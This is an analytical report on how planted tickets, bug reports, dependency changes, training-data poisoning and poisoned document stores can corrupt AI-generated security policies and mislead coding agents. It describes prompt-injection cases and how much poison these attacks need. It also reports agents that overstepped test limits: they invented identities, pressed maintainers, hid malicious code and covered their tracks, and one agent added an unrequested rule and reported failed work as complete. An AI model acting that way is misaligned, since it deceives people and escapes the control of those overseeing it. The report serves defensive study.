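Checking the enforcement code's default isn't enough, because one broad permission in the policy can override it. For example, the access-control service Keycard follows Cedar's rules, so it blocks by default, but it comes with a policy that lets every signed-in user reach every resource until the customer changes it. A false document could add a similarly broad permission to the policy generated from it.

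Defaults also matter within individual rules, because the enforcement code may lack a fact it needs. Suppose one rule allows mail only if the recipient is known to be an employee, and another bans mail if the recipient is known to be an outsider. If the address book has no entry for the recipient, the permission rule blocks the message and the ban lets it through. For this reason, Yu and colleagues' compiler favours the permission form for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

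They also tested a workplace chat agent with one ban that checked a field some of the tools didn't have, so the ban never took effect for those tools. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 runs. An automatic repair that made the rule check a broader set of fields reduced this to zero, but the agent then completed only 14.3 percent of its ordinary tasks, down from 57.1 percent.

### Allowing only what the documents permit

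Kholkar and Ahuja's principle that an agent may do only what its design documents permit is a blocking default applied to documents. It protects well against omissions. If nobody thought to mention salaries, the assistant can't send them, and an attacker who deletes a whole permission only makes the policy narrower. (Deleting a word *inside* a permission is different: "resolved cases" without "resolved" covers open cases as well.)

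A false permission, however, has the same force as a genuine one. Only a separately written ban that the documents' editors cannot change could still stop the mail to the auditor.

A judging model can't provide "default-deny" in the way that code can, although Kholkar and Ahuja describe their system with that term. Their model has to classify every input as inside or outside the application's domain, and the software normally allows whatever the model puts inside. There is no separate result for an input that no rule covers, so the model has to choose one of the two without a rule to go on. In one of their examples, the system allows a request to send something to a Gmail address because it treats the address as anonymised personal data, apparently without checking whether the recipient works for the company.

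### Persistence, spread and delay

A bad rule applies to every later task, so even one that is rarely exploited becomes dangerous over time. Suppose that in one task out of a thousand, an injected instruction makes the assistant try to mail a resolved case to the false auditor. The intended policy would block every attempt, but the false exception allows them. If tasks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *n* tasks is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 percent after 100 tasks, 63 percent after 1,000 and 99 percent after 5,000. The rate of one in a thousand is invented, but with any constant rate above zero, the chance of a leak approaches 100 percent as the number of tasks grows.

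A bad rule may also survive ordinary use. The over-broad rule that Noor and Jiang planted in a self-learning defence stayed in its memory through later harmless tasks. If an organisation corrects a false rule but leaves the false examples in the judging prompt, the model could continue to judge much as before. When Mishra and colleagues combined changed definitions with unchanged examples, their models did poorly by the new definitions.

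A standing rule stays in force across requests, which is useful when the rule is good. Yu and colleagues compared their standing rules with Progent, which writes a policy for each request, on the same banking tasks. Most of the attacks that got past Progent involved requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which didn't name the recipient, so Progent had no basis for restricting who got the money. The standing rule protected the account however the user phrased the request, but a false rule would also apply regardless of phrasing.

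A false document can also affect many agents. If ten agents take their rules from the same data-handling standard, a false exception in it can reach all ten, and the 5,000 tasks in the calculation above might take days instead of months. Fewer may be affected, because the exception does nothing in an agent that can't send mail. A false definition can also affect several rules in one policy. If another rule lets the assistant delete resolved cases after a year, redefining "resolved" exposes open cases to deletion as well.

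A false shared rule does the most harm where it takes priority over rules for individual tasks. Progent lets an organisation set generic policies that apply to all tasks. Shi and colleagues intend people to write these by hand, but a company could presumably generate them from its documents. Progent checks the generic policy first, and checks the current task's policy only if the generic one neither allows nor forbids the tool call. A false permission in the generic policy would therefore override a stricter policy for the task.

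Finally, the harm may come long after the edit, because an opening in the policy does no harm until something makes the agent try an action the policy should have forbidden. By then the false ticket may be months old and closed, and the engineer who approved the rule may have forgotten it or left. An investigator who checks only changes from the week before the leak would then miss the ticket.

The access that a false document creates can grow over time, even if nobody changes the document or the policy. Suppose a false document gives the assistant permission to send the HR team anything in the case portal, which holds only cases at the time. If the company moves its medical notes into the portal a year later, the permission will cover those too.

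## Who can change the documents, and has it happened?

In most organisations, far more people can write in a source document than can edit the policy. Suppose five security engineers can edit the policy file for a human-resources assistant, while 400 people can write in the ticket tracker that its policy generator reads. All 400 can then influence the policy. Some of them may work for other companies, and some accounts with write access may belong to AI agents.

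Researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can steer agents by placing text in issue trackers, error logs and code reviews. In these cases the text changed what an agent did, not the rules that limited it, so none is a confirmed attack on a generated policy. But a policy generator connected to the same issue tracker would read the same text.

### People inside the organisation

Security staff have the least to gain from poisoning a document, because they can usually write or approve rules directly. A dishonest engineer might still poison a product requirement so that the resulting rule looks like somebody else's decision, because a rule added by hand would carry the engineer's name.

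Other employees gain more, because hardly any of them could normally give the assistant permission to mail records outside the company. Product managers and engineers write the documents that Kholkar and Ahuja's Policy-as-Prompt reads, and in many companies anyone on the staff can open a ticket. If a generator turns their sentences into rules, they can grant that permission, perhaps without knowing it. For example, an engineer might write in a design document that the assistant can read the whole case portal, meaning only the test version, and the generator could turn this into permission to read the real one.

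Contractors often have much the same access as employees, but for a limited time. Closing their accounts when the contract ends prevents new edits but leaves the old ones in place, along with any rules made from them. Contractors and employees also know enough about the business to write a believable ticket. A stranger would find it harder to invent a payroll contractor that fits the company's arrangements.

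### Strangers who file issues and error reports

Anyone with an account can usually open an issue (GitHub's name for a ticket) on a public code repository. Once agents began reading issues, strangers had a route to private data. Willison discussed an early case, from May 2025, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. A user asked Claude to look at a project's issues, and an attacker's issue led it to publish the names of the user's private repositories.

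Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) demonstrated a GitHub issue that made the Copilot agent insert a backdoor into a project. The attack worked only if a maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot, but the maintainer may not see what the agent will read. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Khan steered Copilot with a feature request whose malicious text was invisible to the maintainer when assigning it, even in the raw data from GitHub. Khan classes this as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which something can change after a person checks it and before software uses it. A policy generator would have the same flaw if someone approved a ticket on Monday and the generator read an edited version on Tuesday.

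In July 2026, the security firm Noma disclosed GitLost, a similar weakness in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*, Noma's GitHub issue looked like a routine follow-up from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. It also contained an instruction, which the agent followed by posting the contents of a private repository in a public comment. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* adds that the attacker needs no coding skill, special access or stolen password.

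The leaked file was a README in what seems to have been Noma's own test repository, so the demonstration probably harmed nobody. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented it. Expert Insights describes the workflow as misconfigured, and GitHub did design the product with prompt injection in mind. But the mistake is easy to make, because a team only has to let the same agent read strangers' issues and the organisation's private files.

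Noma's issue combined a hidden command with a believable business story. An attacker who wanted to change a policy could use the story without the command.

OpenAI had a comparable problem in the public repository where it develops its coding agent, Codex. It used Codex to suggest labels for new issues, and the settings let any GitHub user start the agent by opening an issue. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026), of the security firm Depi, reported in November that an attacker could use an issue to take over the agent and reach the system that publishes Codex. They write that they gained control over what OpenAI could publish under the name of the Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month.

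Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* ("The Codex sandbox did not hold the AI agent"), reports that Depi ran commands and extracted credentials in its own test environment but did not confirm that it could release a malicious version. Depi also tested the escape from Codex's sandbox, which confines the agent, with a setting that let the agent write files, while OpenAI's public configuration allowed only reading. In June, GitHub had also restricted a mechanism that a later stage of the attack relied on. So OpenAI certainly gave strangers' text to an agent in a sensitive place, but the full path from an issue to a poisoned release is unproven. Antipov found no sign that anyone had infected the official package.

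The researchers received an initial reward of $1,000, and OpenAI corrected the workflow and replaced the agent with a simple model call that has no tools for running commands. This fix works well for issue labelling, because a misled model can now do little worse than choose the wrong label. It would help much less with a policy generator, which can cause harm without any tools because the attacker wants the text it produces.

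Strangers can write to some work systems without an account. Sentry, for example, collects error reports from running software. Websites that use it publish a key in their code so that visitors' browsers can send reports, but anyone can use that key to send a false one. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this, which the firm calls "agentjacking". A developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, and the agent mistakes a false report for Sentry's own advice. The agent then runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions, which can expose cloud keys and GitHub credentials.

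Tenet counted 2,388 organisations with usable keys. It also tested the attack on more than 100 real targets and succeeded 85 percent of the time with popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). Agents ran the code even when instructed in their prompts to ignore untrusted data.

The figure of 2,388 may overstate the risk, because an organisation that accepts false error reports may have no agent that reads them. Tenet also specialises in securing agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The tests are stronger evidence. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, and a criminal could have supplied harmful code instead. Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, and Sentry responded with a narrow filter.

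A false error report that an agent has fetched could also influence a policy if the generator searches the agent's logs for rules, as Kholkar and Ahuja plan.

The attacker can be someone the team already knows. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports a flaw in the official software that connects agents to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing code and projects. The firm Manifold Security found that hidden text in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, could make a reviewer's agent use the reviewer's permissions to access sensitive data without the reviewer's knowledge. The disclosure did not report an actual theft.

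In a company's private project, the person proposing the change is more likely to be a colleague or contractor than an outsider. The attack then lets someone who is only allowed to propose changes use a more senior person's access.

### Authors of dependencies and tool descriptions

Companies also take in text and code from the makers of their tools and software packages. If a policy generator reads tool definitions, whoever maintains a tool can influence the rules about its use. For example, if a maintainer quietly widens the description of a mail tool to cover outside partners, the next policy may become wider too, even if no one at the company has edited anything.

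The author of a software package may be able to change a project's instruction file indirectly, through code that packages often run while a developer installs or builds the project. A system such as Sharma's ContextCov would then turn the altered instructions into checks, as it would after a maintainer's edit.

Attackers have taken over widely used packages. *The Axios Supply Chain Attack* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how a North Korean group compromised Axios, a JavaScript package with more than 70 million downloads a week, on 31 March 2026. Within hours, the malicious code ran inside an OpenAI workflow that controlled signing for its Mac applications, including ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 11 April and began revoking the affected certificate.

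Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid records of origin. These were real attacks, unlike the Codex and GitLost demonstrations. The code ran by itself, so the attacks didn't depend on a model following malicious instructions. Code that reaches a company's build system this way could probably also rewrite an instruction file there.

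### People using someone else's account

An outsider who steals an account gets an insider's access. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious HEIF Upload Reached OpenAI’s Internal GitHub, Researchers Reveal* (2026) describes how researchers got from a public forum to one of OpenAI's internal code repositories. They began with a malicious image file, passed through OpenAI's sign-on system and reached the repository through a connected Codex account. Someone who takes over an account on one service may also gain access to the others linked to it.

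If an attacker used an employee's stolen account to add a false requirement, it would carry that employee's name. A rule that only staff may edit the specification would not stop this, and a reviewer who checked the author's name would see a trusted colleague. The attacker could learn how to write a believable requirement by reading the documents the account can open.

### AI agents that write

AI agents already write some of the documents and code that other agents read. Copilot has written 57 posts on the project blog of GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost case. One of them (GitHub, 2026) describes an agent that cleans up one code file every day, indefinitely.

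An agent like this could put a falsehood into a source document even if nobody had tampered with the agent. Suppose one reads the tickets about the human-resources assistant every week and updates the specification. An outsider's claim about a payroll contractor would then appear in the specification as the work of the company's own agent. If the policy generator read only the specification, nothing in its input would show that the claim came from outside.

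An agent can also deceive people while doing a task it was legitimately given. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. The agents had to solve a challenge in a simulated network, such as finding protected data. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

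In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports that the agent hid the code behind a legitimate bug fix. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. Human attackers had used the same tactic before the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

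The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of noticing unusual traffic leaving its systems, and has found no evidence of real-world harm. However, it admits that several cases were close calls and that the outcome depended on people being alert.

One of the agents also tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and carry them out. Another left public messages telling agents working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these, so text that one agent left in a public work system affected what others did.

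The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, and AISI had not told it to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to investigate the incident. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so it is hard to dismiss the incident as a simple misunderstanding.

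Models from other companies gave similar results, although the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5. Gooding (2026), in *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also used fake accounts and deceptive pull requests, but against simulated projects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the problem to operational security as well as the models' alignment. AISI is tightening its controls on internet access and introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

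These agents were trying to solve a hacking challenge, not to loosen a policy. An agent that is allowed to file tickets might be able to loosen its own policy with much less effort than Mythos 5 put into its fake identities. It could file a plausible request for an exception, and a policy generator that reads the tracker might write the exception into the rules.

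## Is a believable false requirement harder to stop than a hidden command?

A believable false requirement is probably harder to stop than a hidden command. In Anthropic's own tests, its recent models ignore nearly all hidden commands. In other experiments, false requirements have often led coding models to write insecure code. But researchers tested the two attacks on different models under different conditions, and the experiments on false requirements concern generated code, not generated policies.

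### Why the two attacks need different defences

A hidden command works only if the model treats a piece of text as an order. Defenders can use a filter to search for such text, because it addresses a model and ordinary tickets rarely do. Developers can also train a policy generator never to obey commands in the documents it reads. This doesn't make the generator less useful, because its real orders come from the developers.

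Neither advantage applies to a false requirement such as the payroll ticket. Even a perfectly trained generator would turn it into a rule, because a generator that ignored requirements would be useless.

The two attacks sometimes overlap. *RepoGuardBench*, a test of coding agents, treats bug reports and code comments both as information about a program and as possible channels for instructions. A bug report legitimately tells an agent what to change. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. In one example from 2025, an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a restructuring falsely stated that the recipient's assistant was authorized to process employee records. The attack worked half the time in testing.

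### Feature requests that make code insecure

The most detailed evidence on believable requirements comes from a May 2026 study by Li and colleagues, in which a developer passes an outsider's feature request to a coding model. The researchers suspected that models would sacrifice security to meet the request, because the request is explicit and programming tasks usually leave security unstated.

They assembled 75 small programming tasks, three for each of 25 types of security weakness. Most came from existing benchmarks, and a model wrote 22, which the researchers checked. They tested GPT-5.1-chat, GPT-5.2-chat, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. For each model, they kept only the tasks it first solved correctly and securely without interference, which left between 37 tasks (DeepSeek) and 55 (Gemini).

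Another model then identified what a programmer would gain from the insecure alternative to each secure solution, such as simpler code or more flexible searches, and wrote a request for that benefit. A judging model screened out overtly malicious requests. An attack succeeded if the new code still did its job but failed a security check that the original code had passed.

| Class of request | Example | Does a secure solution exist? | Success across the four models | Success on Gemini, without and with a security reminder |
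|---|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | Partial matches in a search | Yes | 81.8–85.7% | 81.8%, 76.4% |
| Practical constraint | Code simple enough for non-specialists to check | Yes | 56.4–61.2% | 56.4%, 43.6% |
| Trade-off against security | Expert users may put their own search logic into the input | No | 91.7–98.1% | 94.4%, 96.4% |

(The paper's introduction gives about 94 to 98 percent for trade-offs, but its detailed results include 91.7 percent for GPT-5.1.)

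One task was to look up a student's record. Gemini's original program kept the user's input separate from the search query. After the request for partial matches, Gemini inserted the input directly into the query, which lets a malicious user change what the query does. It did this even for exact searches, which were not part of the request.

The reminder in the last column was one sentence asking for secure code. It helped a little against the first two classes and not at all against trade-offs.

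The attacker had up to three rounds of rewriting to achieve these rates. In the first round, feature requests succeeded 51.3 percent of the time and trade-offs 83.1 percent. A real attacker may get only one try, but can rehearse on another model. Rehearsal works well for trade-offs, since those that had worked on DeepSeek also worked on each of the other models more than 87 percent of the time. Practical constraints carried over only 5.0 to 15.8 percent of the time. Newer models have since replaced all four, and they may resist these attacks better.

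### What the trade-off requests prove

The study's highest success rate, for trade-off requests, is also its least surprising. These requests ask for something that no secure program can provide, so a model that complies has done what it was told. A human engineer might well do the same if the product's owner asked. The result shows that models rarely refuse such a request, even when nothing establishes that the requester has the authority to give up security. It doesn't show that models forget about security under pressure.

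Feature and constraint requests are better evidence that models drop security without being asked to, because a secure solution was available. The researchers checked 60 of these requests by hand and found only one that didn't fit their definitions. It asked for a feature that no secure program could have provided.

The damage from trade-offs is also easier to detect than the damage from practical constraints. Among the successful attacks on Gemini, the benchmarks' existing security tests missed 9.3 percent of the trade-offs and 55.8 percent of the practical constraints. The researchers found the missed attacks with tests that a model wrote for each case. An attacker who asks for simpler code is less likely to succeed than one who asks for a trade-off, but a successful attack is more likely to go unnoticed.

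### Plausibility matters more than indirectness

Li and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier attack that openly suggested insecure code. They cite a 5.4 percent success rate for that attack on cross-site scripting, a weakness that lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers. In their own seven cross-site scripting cases, feature requests succeeded in all seven and practical constraints succeeded in four.

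But 5.4 percent is an unusually weak result for the earlier attack. The study it comes from, *When “Correct” Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026), reports 40.7 percent for another weakness, the exposure of sensitive information, with GPT-5 mini running in the coding agent OpenHands. The attacker had only one attempt, and suggested recording extra data in the program's logs to help with debugging. According to the project page, such a suggestion looks harmless, whereas models have learned to avoid more obviously dangerous operations. So an open suggestion can work too, if it sounds like something a developer would want.

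Studies of whole bug reports support the same conclusion. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025), 46 of 51 malicious reports led an agent to produce a change that served the attacker. In 13 of 14 cases of one kind, the agent brought back a security flaw that the project had already fixed. The equivalent in a policy would be removing a prohibition added after an incident.

Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*. They made five malicious versions of each of 150 real bug reports, adding a false requirement for supporting code that contained a weakness. Across three models, the agent fixed the bug and also added the weakness in 51.7 percent of cases. The false requirements had little effect on how often the agent fixed the bug, so a project's ordinary tests would give no warning.

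Success depends heavily on how well the attacker tailors the text to the project. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) found that open suggestions worked at most 10 percent of the time, while tailored reports usually succeeded more than 75 percent of the time. When Trad and colleagues tried those tailored reports on newer models, they succeeded only 18.8 to 26.4 percent of the time. The models may have improved, but the researchers also had to reconstruct most of the reports, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

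### How well recent models resist hidden commands

Models have become much better at resisting hidden commands. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.41 percent for Claude Fable 5 against attackers who adapt to the model's responses.

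Other results are less reassuring. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted commands well in the chat but less well when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach a policy generator. Singh, Yang and Chen (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, put malicious instructions into issues, comments and attached files, and 66.5 percent got past all the safeguards of three commercial coding agents. Nearly all the refusals came from the models, not from the agent software around them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective than the GPT models in blocking high-impact actions. All the models in that study are older than Opus 5.

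Where the text appears also matters. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), every agent ignored malicious content in a program's error message, but results were mixed when it was in a project file that looked trustworthy, as specifications and tickets do by design. Error messages are not always safe, though, because Tenet's false error reports did fool agents.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested some of the newest agents in October. Where nothing blocked the agents' requests, they obeyed a planted instruction in only 2 of 15 runs. In the same study, a rules file written in good faith called for a safeguard against processing the same request twice, which the tasks had not asked for. Three agents followed the task, but OpenAI's Codex followed the rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the work complete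 although it had failed more than half of those tests. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that an agent can be good at ignoring planted commands and still follow a requirement that doesn't fit its task.

### Poisoned repositories and the user's request

An attacker can also hide malicious code in a project's files, without any text that addresses the model. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, did this in 20 real projects and ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 on them 1,920 times. The hidden code tried to steal data, and its success depended strongly on what the user had asked for:

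| User's request | Data stolen |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Even when the agent had read a poisoned file, it warned the user in 35.7 percent of installations and only 11.3 percent of test runs. Zhu and colleagues explain that the agent treated installation files as something to inspect and test files as something to run. Explicit security rules produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce the thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks best. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) had more success with software that refined its disguises against each target. It succeeded 65 to 75 percent of the time overall, depending on the agent.

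A policy generator's task is to translate documents into policies, which seems closer to running tests than to inspecting an installation. If the same pattern holds, the generator will seldom check what it reads unless its developers make checking a separate task.

### What filters and detectors look for

An injection detector classifies each incoming text as malicious or ordinary before the agent acts on it. The obvious clues are text that addresses a model, orders to disregard earlier rules, and content that a human reader can't see. OpenAI says these detectors don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because catching them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

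The payroll ticket contains none of these clues, so a detector would have to check it against the company's list of contractors.

Trad and colleagues tested four judging models that were told to look for weakened checks, invented functions and inconsistent examples, as well as attempts to manipulate the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 98.5 percent of texts correctly in an older set of attacks, but only 66.0 percent in the researchers' own, more natural set. Its scores imply that it caught about 60 percent of that set's 750 malicious reports and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 150 genuine ones. When it was also given the finished code and a security scanner's results, its accuracy rose to 75.8 percent.

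The judges' explanations for 600 of their misses show that in 359 cases they mistook the malicious part for an ordinary bug fix or feature. In 161 cases they were looking for an explicit sign of bad intent, which a competent attacker will not supply.

Even a detector that catches 60 percent of false requests would be hard to use on a busy ticket tracker. If there were 1,000 genuine requests for every false one, a detector with Sonnet's rates would flag 20 genuine requests and catch 0.6 false ones on average, so only about 3 percent of its warnings would be right. The real figure could easily be lower, because a genuine request for a new permission looks more suspicious than a genuine bug report.

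Detectors are still useful against crude hidden commands, which take an attacker almost no effort to try. But OpenAI advises assuming that some manipulation will succeed and limiting the harm it can do. It gives the example of a customer service agent who may believe a false story but cannot pay out more than a fixed amount in refunds.

### From generated code to generated policies

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tries Li and colleagues' attack on a policy generator. Some differences between code and policies should make the attack harder. The main one is that a policy is almost entirely about security, and the researchers blame the failures on security being unstated.

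Evidence on whether stating security goals helps is mixed. In *Specification Before Generation* (2026), giving five models a specification cut the number of problems a scanner found from 53 to 11 per 250 programs, with no attacker involved. Dhuri gave agents much the same specification for longer tasks and found no real bugs of the kinds tested for, with or without it, so that test could not show a benefit. Zhao (2025) found that naming the relevant weakness in the request raised the share of secure code by only about 3 percentage points. In Peng and colleagues' study, a general safety instruction reduced one model's rate of exposing sensitive information under attack from 54.2 to 43.3 percent, compared with 0.8 percent without an attack. Stating security goals probably lowers the risk for policies too, but these results give no reason to expect it to eliminate the risk.

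Policies are also shorter than programs. A permission to mail an outside contractor may take a single line, and a security engineer can understand it without tracing how data moves through thousands of lines of code. Companies probably review such rules more often than ordinary code changes, but only one of the five generators described earlier, Policy-as-Prompt, requires review.

Another difference favours the attacker. A model can satisfy a feature request with secure code, but a policy generator can respond safely to a false permission only by leaving it out. The closest match in Li and colleagues' study is therefore the trade-off class, which succeeded most often. The attacker may not even need persuasive wording, because the generator grants permissions as part of its normal work.

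The subtler requests could carry over as well. Someone might ask for a policy that non-specialists can read, or for fewer refusals of employees' requests. Neither request mentions a new permission, but a generator could satisfy either by merging rules or dropping conditions. Claude dropped conditions in Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's single-prompt test even without such a request. Li and colleagues' tasks on authorisation code, which controls who may do what, are the closest to policy writing. In those tasks, feature requests succeeded in 92.5 percent of cases and practical constraints in 57.9 percent, about the same as in the study as a whole.

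## How little false material is enough?

Very little false material is enough. In published experiments, about 250 documents in the training data put a hidden fault in language models, and one planted document changed the answer a model gave after searching a document store. A single attack caused a defence to generate a rule that blocked most of the legitimate requests it applied to. Nobody seems to have measured how much false material it takes to corrupt a generator that writes policies from specifications and tickets, but a single sentence could well be enough.

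### Training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage, which suggested that large models were fairly safe, because they train on so much text that even a small percentage is more than an attacker could plant.

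Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

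The same held for fine-tuning, a later, much smaller round of training that shapes a model's behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. A likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

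However, simple faults like producing gibberish or switching from English to German are much easier to teach than a harmful action that suits the situation. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a fault planted early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching fault.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning survives later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The poison taught the agent to download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. In one test, the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, the largest agent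 issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the triggering requests. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 percent.

That 0.1 percent amounted to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 planted documents, the agent issued the command for 1.4 percent of requests containing the rare string. So the figure of 250 documents is a good guide to simple faults, but an attacker who wants a reliable harmful action probably needs many more.

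The form of the planted text made a large difference. Plain statements that looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change that gave the false rule as a fact, reached 92.7 percent. Imitation conversations in which a model carried out the harmful action reached only 3.2 percent. As with the false requirements in tickets and bug reports, believable statements were both more effective and harder to filter.

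It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' tests, attack success rose steeply with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for comments planted in public discussions to make a model favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the largest kept less than 15 percent. The largest model in that study had 1.3 billion parameters, so neither result is strong evidence about the models companies use today.

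The percentage of corrupted training text still matters for some purposes. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how a model's general quality declines as that percentage grows. For hidden faults, though, a smaller percentage can make the poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy fine-tuned on the same lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users answered in German 72 percent of the time when the request mentioned Michael.

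They attribute this to the contrast that the clean lists provide. If every example mentions Michael, the model doesn't learn to connect the name with anything unusual. When most examples contain neither the name nor the oddity, the connection is easy to learn. The effect also appeared with more worrying material, examples of a model gaming its tests. Diluting them raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 percent, though only under the unusual prompt that had accompanied those examples. A developer who tests suspicious data on its own could therefore conclude that it is harmless and add it to a training set where it does harm.

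### Planted pages in a document store

Poisoning a model's training data is a roundabout way to change one company's policy. An attacker can reach the generator more directly if it searches a document store for its source material. The five generators described earlier read whatever documents their users supply, but a company with thousands of specifications and tickets may prefer one that finds the relevant passages itself. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), would work roughly as follows for the human-resources assistant:

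1. Software splits every document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The generator asks a question, such as who may receive case summaries, and the software converts the question in the same way.
3. The software picks the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, often five or ten.
4. The model reads those passages and writes a rule.

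A planted page works only if the search retrieves it and the model uses its claim over those in the genuine passages retrieved with it. The attacker's chance of success is the probability that the page is retrieved multiplied by the probability that, once it is retrieved, the model uses its claim.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced this kind of attack for systems that answer questions. Each planted text combined a false answer with wording close to the expected question, so that the search would find it. Five texts per question were enough for a 90 percent success rate in a database of millions of texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number to one. By October 2026, one document per target was a common enough limit that *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) could compare its attack with four others under the same limit.

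Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, give the most detailed results for a single document. Theirs contains no instruction to the model. It acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that made the answer obsolete, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. They tried it on 100 questions from each of three standard sets, using four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. All 100 planted documents were in the store at once:

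| Question set | Honest passages in the store | Planted documents | Success across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 100 | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 100 | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 100 | 61–63% |

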